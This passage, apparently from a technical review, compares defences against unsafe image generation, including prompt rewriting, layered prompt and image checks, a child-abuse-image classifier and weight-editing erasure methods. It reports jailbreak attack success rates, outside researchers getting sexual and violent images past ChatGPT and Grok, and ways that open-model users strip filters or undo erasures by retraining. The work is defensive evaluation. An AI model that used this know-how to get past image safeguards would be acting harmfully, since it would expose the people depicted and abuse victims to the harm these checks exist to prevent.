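3. SPOT picks the version with the lowest cost, and searches again from there for up to three rounds unless the risk score is already at or below the target.
4. The generator draws an image from the chosen prompt. A vision-language model trained to judge safety scores the picture in the same way, and SPOT accepts it if the score is at most 0.05. Otherwise the whole procedure starts again from the user's prompt.

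The cost in the third step is

cost = distance + 20 · max(0, risk − 0.05)

where the distance is the angle, in radians, between sentence embeddings of the rewrite and the user's prompt. A prompt that looks harmless from the start has a cost of zero and stays as it is. For risky prompts, the weight of 20 strongly favours safety. A safe rewrite about something unrelated, at a right angle to the original, would cost 1.57. A nearly unchanged one with a risk score of 0.13 would cost at least 1.6, so SPOT would choose the unrelated one.

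Scoring the text first means far fewer images need to be generated. Lee and colleagues generated images from 1,000 risky prompts without rewriting them, and only 4.4% passed the image check. Of the ten prompts the language model rated safest, nine passed. Using text scores for the search and the image check only at the end reduced the average time per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.93 to 0.38 seconds.

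On that model, SPOT lowered the share of inappropriate images to 4% on CoProV2, 6% on I2P and 4% on Unsafe Diffusion. VALOR left 16% to 18% in the same tests. IPR, which also checks generated images while refining a prompt, left 8% or 9%. Q16 and NudeNet, rather than SPOT's own checker, classified the images for these figures. On SDXL, without retuning, SPOT left 2% to 4% of images inappropriate.

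Four attacks on the CoProV2 prompts raised SPOT's rate from 4% to at most 6%. All four predate SPOT, and an attack aimed at both its rewriter and its checker might raise the rate further.

Using larger Qwen language models reduced the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 14% at half a billion parameters to 4% at the larger sizes, but most of the improvement came by 7 billion. Similarly, in the VALOR results, a very small language model did badly and the larger ones differed little.

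SPOT left 97.7% of harmless COCO captions unchanged, compared with 92.4% for VALOR and 54.9% for IPR. SPOT's FID and CLIP scores were almost identical to the original generator's. LatentGuard and GuardT2I, which refuse suspicious prompts before generating an image, refused 13.5% and 32.9% of the same captions.

However, COCO is an unusually favourable test for SPOT. SPOT's image checker accepts only pictures that would suit a children's book or a "COCO-style dataset safe for toddlers", and it must reject doubtful cases. The rewriter is instructed to make every scene bright, cheerful and relaxed, even if the user asked for a different atmosphere. COCO scenes such as kitchens and giraffes easily meet that standard. A funeral, a storm at sea or a poster for a horror film might not, although most operators would consider them acceptable.

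For one test prompt about xenophobic graffiti, SPOT's rewrites describe cheerful murals of a diverse community. These descriptions are safe, but someone illustrating an article about hate crime would get the opposite of what they needed.

The image check's pass rate also shows how strict it is. Q16 and NudeNet flag about half of the images from CoProV2 prompts, but SPOT's checker rejected 95.6% of such images in the 1,000-prompt test. Judged by those two detectors, it must have rejected roughly nine out of ten safe images. With that false-alarm rate, it would need a miss rate of about 0.5% to divide the odds by 18, as the classifier in the earlier example did. An operator could make both stages more lenient by raising the target τ, but this would also increase the share of inappropriate images.

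SPOT used 1.78 attempts per prompt on average. For 3.6% of prompts, every attempt failed the check, and SPOT returned the last image anyway. Refusing to return an image in those cases would be easy and might remove many of the remaining failures, but Lee and colleagues do not report how many of those images were unsafe.

SPOT and the suffix search of Zhang and colleagues are both black-box methods. The suffix search uses returned images to choose the wording, whereas SPOT uses them to decide whether to deliver an image.

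### Several checks in one service

Commercial image services usually combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a classifier that can refuse a request before generation starts. A second model then checks all text and images that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. The "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing, is also trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

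OpenAI tested these layers on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. It generated the images even when the prompt check would have refused, so it could measure each layer separately. A grading model judged every image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke OpenAI's policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
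| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Of all images, forbidden and missed by both checks | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The prompt check already worked fairly well, and adding the image check cut the rate of forbidden images let through by a factor of roughly four to six. In instant mode, the prompt check alone would have let through forbidden images in 5.0% of cases, and the image check lowered this to 0.87%. In thinking mode, it lowered the rate from 3.5% to 0.84%.

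The two checks also make largely separate mistakes. In instant mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the forbidden images and the image check missed 12.7%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 2.9% of the images, and in fact both missed 3.9%. In thinking mode, the expected figure is 12.0% and the measured figure is 12.5%. This is good evidence for combining a prompt check with an image check, since a second check would add little if it failed on the same cases as the first.

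Thinking mode's checks caught a smaller share of forbidden images, but this doesn't mean the mode is less safe. Its model had already turned many requests into harmless ones, so fewer forbidden images reached the checks, and those that did were probably less obvious. A layer's catch rate depends on what earlier layers let through, so comparing catch rates between two systems can be misleading.

OpenAI reports that more than 99% of outputs in the test were safe in both modes, but that figure counts blocked images as safe. If the checks never blocked a harmless image, 1.1% of the images delivered in instant mode would be forbidden, and if they did block some, the share would be higher. The card doesn't report how often the checks blocked harmless images in this test, so their effect on ordinary users is unknown.

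The true rate of missed images could also be higher than 0.87%, because the grader is a model and may miss the same images that the checks miss. Even at 0.87%, 100 independent tries would have about a 58% chance of producing at least one forbidden image. However, OpenAI chose these prompts to be difficult, and ordinary requests should lead to far fewer failures. The test covered Images 2.0, not the newer gpt-image-2.5.

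A check of this kind can cover content that a nudity detector cannot recognise. OpenAI asked the model for infographics and similar pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. An expert found that a few were accurate enough that they might help, so OpenAI wrote a separate policy for biological risk and applied it to all inputs and outputs.

Checking the returned image can take a lot of computation. OpenAI describes a model called Safety Reasoner that applies a written policy to each case, so the policy can change without retraining. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computation.

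### A classifier for child sexual abuse material

Redrawing would be the wrong response to some content even if it worked perfectly. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, and a company that finds such material has to review and report it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for finding images of child sexual abuse, free for vetted organisations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), to get access an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit. ROOST makes software for this work and was a partner in the launch.

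The classifier looks for images that nobody has identified before, including AI-generated ones. Older systems compare a picture with digital fingerprints of known material, so they cannot recognize a newly generated picture.

False alarms matter a great deal because abusive images are rare among user uploads. Suppose that 100 out of a million images are abusive, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,090 images, of which only 8% would be abusive, and human reviewers would have to look at all 1,090.

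Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct. Among early users, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These two figures cannot be compared, because fal measured how many flags were correct and SafetyKit measured how many relevant cases were detected.

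OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and where it fails. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this rare in a field that relies on a handful of opaque classifiers. According to the card, the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups, so its miss rate for Black children was 2.5 to 4 times as high. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

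Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether other classifiers do better, because their developers do not publish such figures. They expect similar disparities in them, given earlier findings on text moderation and image filters. Any image check can miss far more images in some groups than a single miss rate, like the m in the redrawing formula, suggests.

When a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. Refusal needs this limit on attempts, because otherwise a user could keep trying until a check makes a mistake.

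### Why outsiders cannot tell which layer failed

Outside testers have got past the combined safeguards of commercial services. According to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), the BBC reported in June 2026 that Mindgard, a British security company, had made ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images, and OpenAI responded that it had added safeguards against that type of prompt. Mindgard had previously found that ChatGPT could produce nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers said another approach still worked, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a prompt that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok.

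In October 2026 Ars Technica reported that researchers at White Circle had obtained nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models. Gen-ai.news summarised the finding in *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Kern (2026) writes in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that newer models were reportedly more vulnerable than older ones.

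These incidents do not contradict OpenAI's average of less than 1%, since outside testers look for the few prompts that succeed nearly every time.

It is also hard to tell from the incidents which safeguard to repair. When a forbidden image reaches the user, the prompt check has let the request through, the model has drawn it and the image check has missed it, but an outsider sees only the combined result. In OpenAI's own figures, its two modes let through forbidden images at almost the same rate, 0.87% and 0.84%, so someone testing them from outside would see practically no difference. Yet instant mode relied more on the checks to stop such images, while thinking mode relied more on the model.

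Blocked requests are often just as hard to interpret. A refusal might come from the prompt check, the model or the image check. If the service returns a harmless picture, it may have reworded the request, the model may have avoided the content, or that image may have been safe by chance. AWS's Stable Image Ultra is a partial exception because its response shows where a filter stopped the request, but it gives no such message when a request passes every filter.

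The same uncertainty applies to repairs. Capital FM reports further protections that encourage ChatGPT's model not to draw images in response to the prompt, which suggests that OpenAI changed more than a filter. But to an outside user, a retrained model and a filter for one pattern of wording could look identical until someone tries a different wording.

A customer can still measure how often the whole service fails on the customer's own prompts, and can run its own image check after the provider's. If that check caught 80% of the forbidden images that OpenAI's layers missed, the failure rate in instant mode would fall from 0.87% to 0.17%. It would probably catch a smaller share than usual, because a capable classifier has already missed these images. A classifier with a different design and different training images would have a better chance of catching them than one similar to the provider's.

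## Does access to the model's internals buy reliability?

Access to the model's internals usually helps against adversarial nudity prompts, but it does not guarantee a better defence. In tests of several kinds of defence on the same prompts, methods that retrain the model fail least often. The best sampling-time method does about as well as quick weight edits, and some weight edits do worse than a negative prompt. A defender with access only to prompts and images has the least influence over what the model generates, but can still withhold an image from the user.

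### Searching for a safer prompt

When a detector flags an image, DiSCO, the black-box suffix search by Zhang and colleagues, looks for words to add to the prompt that will make the same system generate a safer image.

People label the 25 safe and 25 unsafe reference images, which the system generates from I2P prompts. The search therefore does not directly optimise the score of the detector later used to evaluate the result.

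CLIP compares each candidate's image with eight safe and eight unsafe references, drawn afresh at every step:

score = ½ · (average similarity to the safe images) − ½ · (average similarity to the unsafe images)

An image with average similarities of 0.70 and 0.60 scores 0.05. One with 0.72 and 0.50 scores 0.11, so the search would prefer it.

The suffix grows by one token at a time:

1. A language model, Llama 3 8B, proposes four tokens that could follow the user's prompt.
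2. The generator draws a rough image for each version, using four denoising steps, and CLIP scores the images.
3. The search keeps the four best versions and tries four continuations of each, which takes 16 images per step.
4. After 12 tokens, the generator draws the final image from the best prompt at full quality.

The first token takes four trial images and the other 11 take 16 each, for a total of 180.

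### The same attacks at different levels of access

Zhang and colleagues ran four sets of adversarial nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, undefended and with each of four defences. They also added DiSCO to all five systems. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, measured with NudeNet.

| System | Access the defence needs | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average | Average with DiSCO |
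|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 89.5 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.1 | 67.1 | 46.2 |
| SLD-Max | Noise predictions | 72.6 | 30.9 | 52.5 | 6.7 | 40.7 | 23.0 |
| SAFREE | Embeddings and activations | 52.6 | 22.2 | 33.6 | 4.9 | 28.3 | 12.6 |
| RECE | Weights | 3.2 | 11.1 | 32.0 | 4.4 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| ESD | Weights | 23.2 | 14.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 4.8 |

On average, defences with more access to the model fail less often. DiSCO alone has an average failure rate of 46.2%, higher than any of the four defences that use internal access, and the two that edit the model's weights have the lowest rates.

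The averages give each prompt set equal weight, although MMA-Diffusion supplies 812 of the 1,439 prompts. If every prompt counts equally, the rates are about 38% for SLD-Max, 25% for SAFREE, 20% for RECE and 7% for ESD. RECE is then much closer to SAFREE than to ESD, the other weight edit. MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeed almost as often against RECE as against SAFREE.

### How much the search contributes

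Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of DiSCO on 340 prompts that had all produced flagged images on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adding a suffix without searching for a good one cut the failure rate from 100% to 73.2%, and the full search lowered it to 63.1%. Almost three quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding a suffix, without the search.

Some of that may not be due to the words. The 340 prompts qualified because one image from each had failed, and some of those images probably failed by chance. A second image from the unchanged prompt would sometimes have passed, but the comparison did not test this.

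The search helped, beating unsearched suffixes on all four prompt sets, but almost all of its benefit came from the unsafe references. Scoring candidates only by their similarity to safe images left 73.0% of prompts failing, no better than an unsearched suffix, while scoring them only by their distance from unsafe images left 63.8%. A customer of a paid service will find the unsafe references hardest to collect.

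A larger search helps somewhat. With 32 added tokens and 500 trial images, 56.5% of the prompts still failed.

DiSCO did better in a test against APT, an attack that also appends a fluent suffix. On undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, DiSCO cut NudeNet's detection rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and Q16's from 13.4% to 2.6%. With RECE, Q16's rate fell from 15.6% to 0.2%, although NudeNet had flagged only 2.7% of the images. The search must therefore have changed many prompts whose images NudeNet had not flagged, so unlucky first draws can't explain the whole improvement. But the test did not include a comparison with suffixes chosen without a search.

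### A usable picture instead of a refusal

In the main test, NudeNet both triggers DiSCO and scores the result. Zhang and colleagues count an image as safe if NudeNet does not flag it on the first check. A service that withheld every flagged image would therefore score zero on the same measure without any search, whether or not it used another defence.

DiSCO's advantage over refusal is that the user can still get a picture. At the average rates for RECE, 127 of every 1,000 adversarial prompts produce a flagged image, and 40 still do after the search. If the service refuses those 40, it delivers 87 more pictures than it would by refusing all 127. It also takes slightly more risk because, as with redrawing, the detector may miss unwanted content in the new images.

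Those 87 pictures are of little use to people who wanted nudity, but more useful to someone whose harmless request happened to go wrong. On ordinary I2P prompts, DiSCO cut the share of images that Q16 flagged, averaged across seven kinds of harm, by 48% to 69%, depending on the defence it was added to.

Because of the extra pictures, a flagged prompt took about 72 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an Nvidia V100 chip, compared with 2.8 seconds for an ordinary image. If the detector flagged 1% of requests, the average delay would be only about 0.7 seconds, but a service under attack would have to run the search far more often. Zhang and colleagues found that the suffix can also take over the picture, occasionally bringing in subjects that are common in the training data, such as the Minions from the animated films.

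Internal access allows a more local repair. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network near the end of denoising to mark any region of the picture that looks unsafe. A second model generates five replacements for that region. The sampler continues with the best one if it looks safer than the original and meets minimum standards for quality and for matching the prompt. Otherwise it continues with the original.

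The method worked much better on an older model than on a newer one. It cut the success rate of one attack, SneakyPrompt, from 7.00% to 1.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 8.25% to 6.99% on FLUX.1-dev. Dhoot and colleagues took the rates without the defense from a published benchmark, so small changes may partly reflect differences between the two test runs. Their inspecting network also missed 22% of the nude images in its own test set, and the method cannot repair images that the network misses.

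### Adding an outer layer to an inner one

DiSCO treats the generator and any defence inside it as one system, so an operator can combine it with a weight edit. Combining it with RECE gave the lowest average in the test, 4.0%, followed by ESD at 4.8%. DiSCO removed 31% of the failures on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43% with SLD-Max and 68% with RECE.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger reductions to the inner defence, which has already moved most of the system's output towards safe images, so the suffix has less to correct. Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose a typical flagged prompt produces an unsafe image 90% of the time on the undefended model but only 40% of the time with RECE. Drawing one more image from the unchanged prompt, without searching for a suffix, would then clear 10% of the flagged cases on the undefended model and 60% with RECE. The test of unsearched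 suffixes covered only the undefended model, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

There is a case for using both layers whichever is right, because the inner defence reduces the number of images the outer one has to handle, and with it the number of slow searches and refusals. For a provider, that may matter more than the last few percentage points on a benchmark.

### Sampling-time methods against weight edits

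Jain and colleagues compared more methods than Zhang and colleagues did, and grouped them by whether they train new weights, compute them with a formula, or work only during sampling. The table shows some of their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Ring-A-Bell column covers only the shortest prompts, and the last two columns are for ordinary images from COCO captions. Lower is better except for the CLIP score.

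| Method | Type | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | | 93.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.7 | 0.304 |
| AdvUnlearn | Trained edit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 0.286 |
| MACE | Trained edit | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 16.8 | 0.287 |
| AGE | Trained edit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 17.4 | 0.291 |
| Receler | Trained edit | 2.1 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 17.1 | 0.301 |
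| ESD | Trained edit | 35.8 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 15.5 | 18.2 | 0.302 |
| Concept Ablation | Trained edit | 89.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 24.1 | 0.301 |
| RECE | Formula | 5.3 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 0.302 |
| UCE | Formula | 12.6 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 18.0 | 0.302 |
| TraSCE | Sampling | 2.1 | 16.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 17.4 | 0.299 |
| Negative prompt | Sampling | 34.7 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 18.3 | 0.301 |
| SAFREE | Sampling | 55.8 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 19.3 | 0.301 |

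TraSCE, which changes the guidance at every sampling step, let through fewer unwanted images than UCE on all four prompt sets, and fewer than RECE and ESD on three each. A method can therefore do as well as the simpler weight edits without access to the weights, although TraSCE still needs access to the sampling loop.

This result is less certain than it looks in the table, because Jain and colleagues both designed TraSCE and tested it. When Choi and colleagues tested it, 49.0% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, a higher rate than for any weight edit in that column.

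AdvUnlearn, MACE and AGE, the three methods with rates below 3% on every set, all train new weights, but they lose some accuracy on ordinary prompts. Their CLIP scores are between 0.286 and 0.291, while most of the other methods stay close to the original 0.304. MACE's pictures match their captions less well than before, but an operator who checked only FID would miss this, because the pictures look about as realistic and the FID is almost unchanged.

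For violence, two sampling-time methods, SLD-Max and TraSCE, did better than every weight edit tested. They let through 40.4% and 50.0% of the Ring-A-Bell violence prompts, compared with 86.0% for ESD, 89.2% for RECE and 89.8% for UCE. Those gaps are large even allowing for the detector's unreliability. But a plain negative prompt, which also works at sampling time, let through 94.8%.

Weight edits also fared worse on FLUX.1-dev, a newer type of model. On I2P, NudeNet made 605 detections for the original model, 506 with ESD, 256 with MACE and 173 with UCE. UCE's images were also clearly worse. EraseAnything, a weight edit for this type of model, left 199 detections, while TraSCE left 10. These figures are for ordinary prompts, and methods adapted from Stable Diffusion may not have had the best settings for FLUX.

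### What retraining can add

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer weight edit, shows more clearly what full access can achieve. It addresses a weakness in the training of many edits, which often uses noisy latents produced by the original model. Once the edited model starts to draw something different, it reaches latents that its training did not cover, and the unwanted content can return.

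OPSD-Erase therefore lets the edited model generate from noise during training and corrects it on the latents it reaches. For an unwanted prompt, the model is trained to match the step that a frozen copy of the original would take for a safe version of that prompt. For a harmless prompt, it is trained to match the original's usual step. This training requires access to the weights and control of the whole sampling loop.

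On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method let through at most 2% of prompts from any of four adversarial sets, with almost no change in FID. It also worked on Z-Image, a newer open model that predicts a velocity, as FLUX does. It lowered the share of prompts that got through from 42.3% to zero for MMA-Diffusion and from 41.8% to 1.3% for Ring-A-Bell. Z-Image's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, fell slightly, from 61.2 to 59.1.

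Zheng and colleagues then tried to erase all seven I2P categories from Z-Image. An edit modelled on ESD gave the lowest share of unsafe images, at 1.3%, compared with 4.1% for OPSD-Erase and 12.2% for the unmodified model. But the model edited this way could no longer follow most prompts, and its GenEval score fell to 14.5, while OPSD-Erase scored 55.2.

### Why the rankings disagree

Published results for the same method can differ widely. On the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, ESD let through 14.8% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 15.5% in Jain and colleagues' test. Zheng and colleagues report 77.5%, which is higher than the 57.8% for their undefended model. ESD's versions and settings vary, so an operator cannot assume that a particular copy will perform as well as the best published one.

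Reliability also depends on what an edit targets. When Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary prompts from all seven I2P categories, the ranking from their nudity tests largely reversed. On average, Q16 flagged 9.8% of images with SLD-Max, 27.8% with SAFREE, 31.7% with ESD and 35.6% with RECE. ESD and RECE, which edit the model's weights, were probably set up to remove nudity, whereas SLD's standard safety text names many kinds of harm. Zheng and colleagues report that when the edits targeted all seven categories, RECE left 8.5% of images unsafe, SAFREE 8.8% and SLD 20.8%.

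But aiming an edit at more kinds of harm does not always work. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, giving the text-based ones the same 14 keywords for nudity, violence and horror. The table shows the share of the original model's unsafe images that six of the methods removed.

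| Method | Four sets of risky prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 91.8% | 96.1% | 33.4 |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 34.3% | 26.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 51.2 |
| UCE | 26.1% | 45.6% | |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 17.8 |

SLD-Max removed the most unwanted images on both the risky and the adversarial prompts, but it also made ordinary images worse. A plain negative prompt beat every weight edit on the risky prompts but did much worse on the adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weight edits did poorly because they depend on settings chosen for each concept. Operators can change the text for a sampling-time method in seconds, whereas a weight edit may need new settings and more testing.

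All these comparisons rely heavily on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the ranking may not hold for current models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks on undefended Stable Diffusion 3 succeeded 18.9% of the time on average, less often than attacks on version 1.4 with SAFREE. Most of the adversarial tests also cover only nudity.

Testing with fixed prompts is uneven because the P4D prompts were made to attack ESD and SLD, but not RECE, SAFREE or TraSCE. A fair test would search for new prompts against each defence with the same budget. Until someone does that for all these methods, a gap of a few percentage points is little evidence that one is more reliable than another.

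### Hosted services and downloaded models

A defence also has to stay in place, which depends on who runs the model. Users of a hosted service cannot switch off TraSCE or skip the image check, so a sampling-time method or an outer filter can protect the service as well as a weight edit with the same failure rate.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that anyone who runs the model themselves can remove those layers, including Stable Diffusion's own safety filter. Chen and colleagues make the same point about SLD and negative prompts, and conclude that such methods may be unsuitable for open-source models despite their good scores. Users could leave out DiSCO just as easily.

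Outer layers are still somewhat useful in an open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated people.

A weight edit is harder to discard because it is part of the file that people download. Retraining can still undo it, and *Erased but Recoverable* notes that existing methods were designed with limited attention to whether an erasure lasts through later fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks that OPSD-Erase is meant to resist, arguing that it can in principle bring back any erased concept. Their low rates therefore apply only when people use the downloaded model without retraining it.

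Many people with access to a model's internals do not use it to suppress unwanted images. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, fine-tuned versions of open models contribute more to creating non-consensual intimate images than the original models do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes modified open image models as the most common tools for generating child sexual abuse material, and calls technical safeguards for open models immature.

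Removing sexual images from the training data offers more protection than a filter, because users must teach the model to draw nudity before they can misuse it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* considers this a substantial barrier and cites image models as a notable success for data filtering. But only a developer with that data and the budget for a full training run can do this.

Keeping the weights private does not guarantee reliable suppression either. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that closed models can also be severely misused when their controls are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar hosted systems. A provider that keeps its weights private therefore still has to test against attacks developed with full access to a related model.
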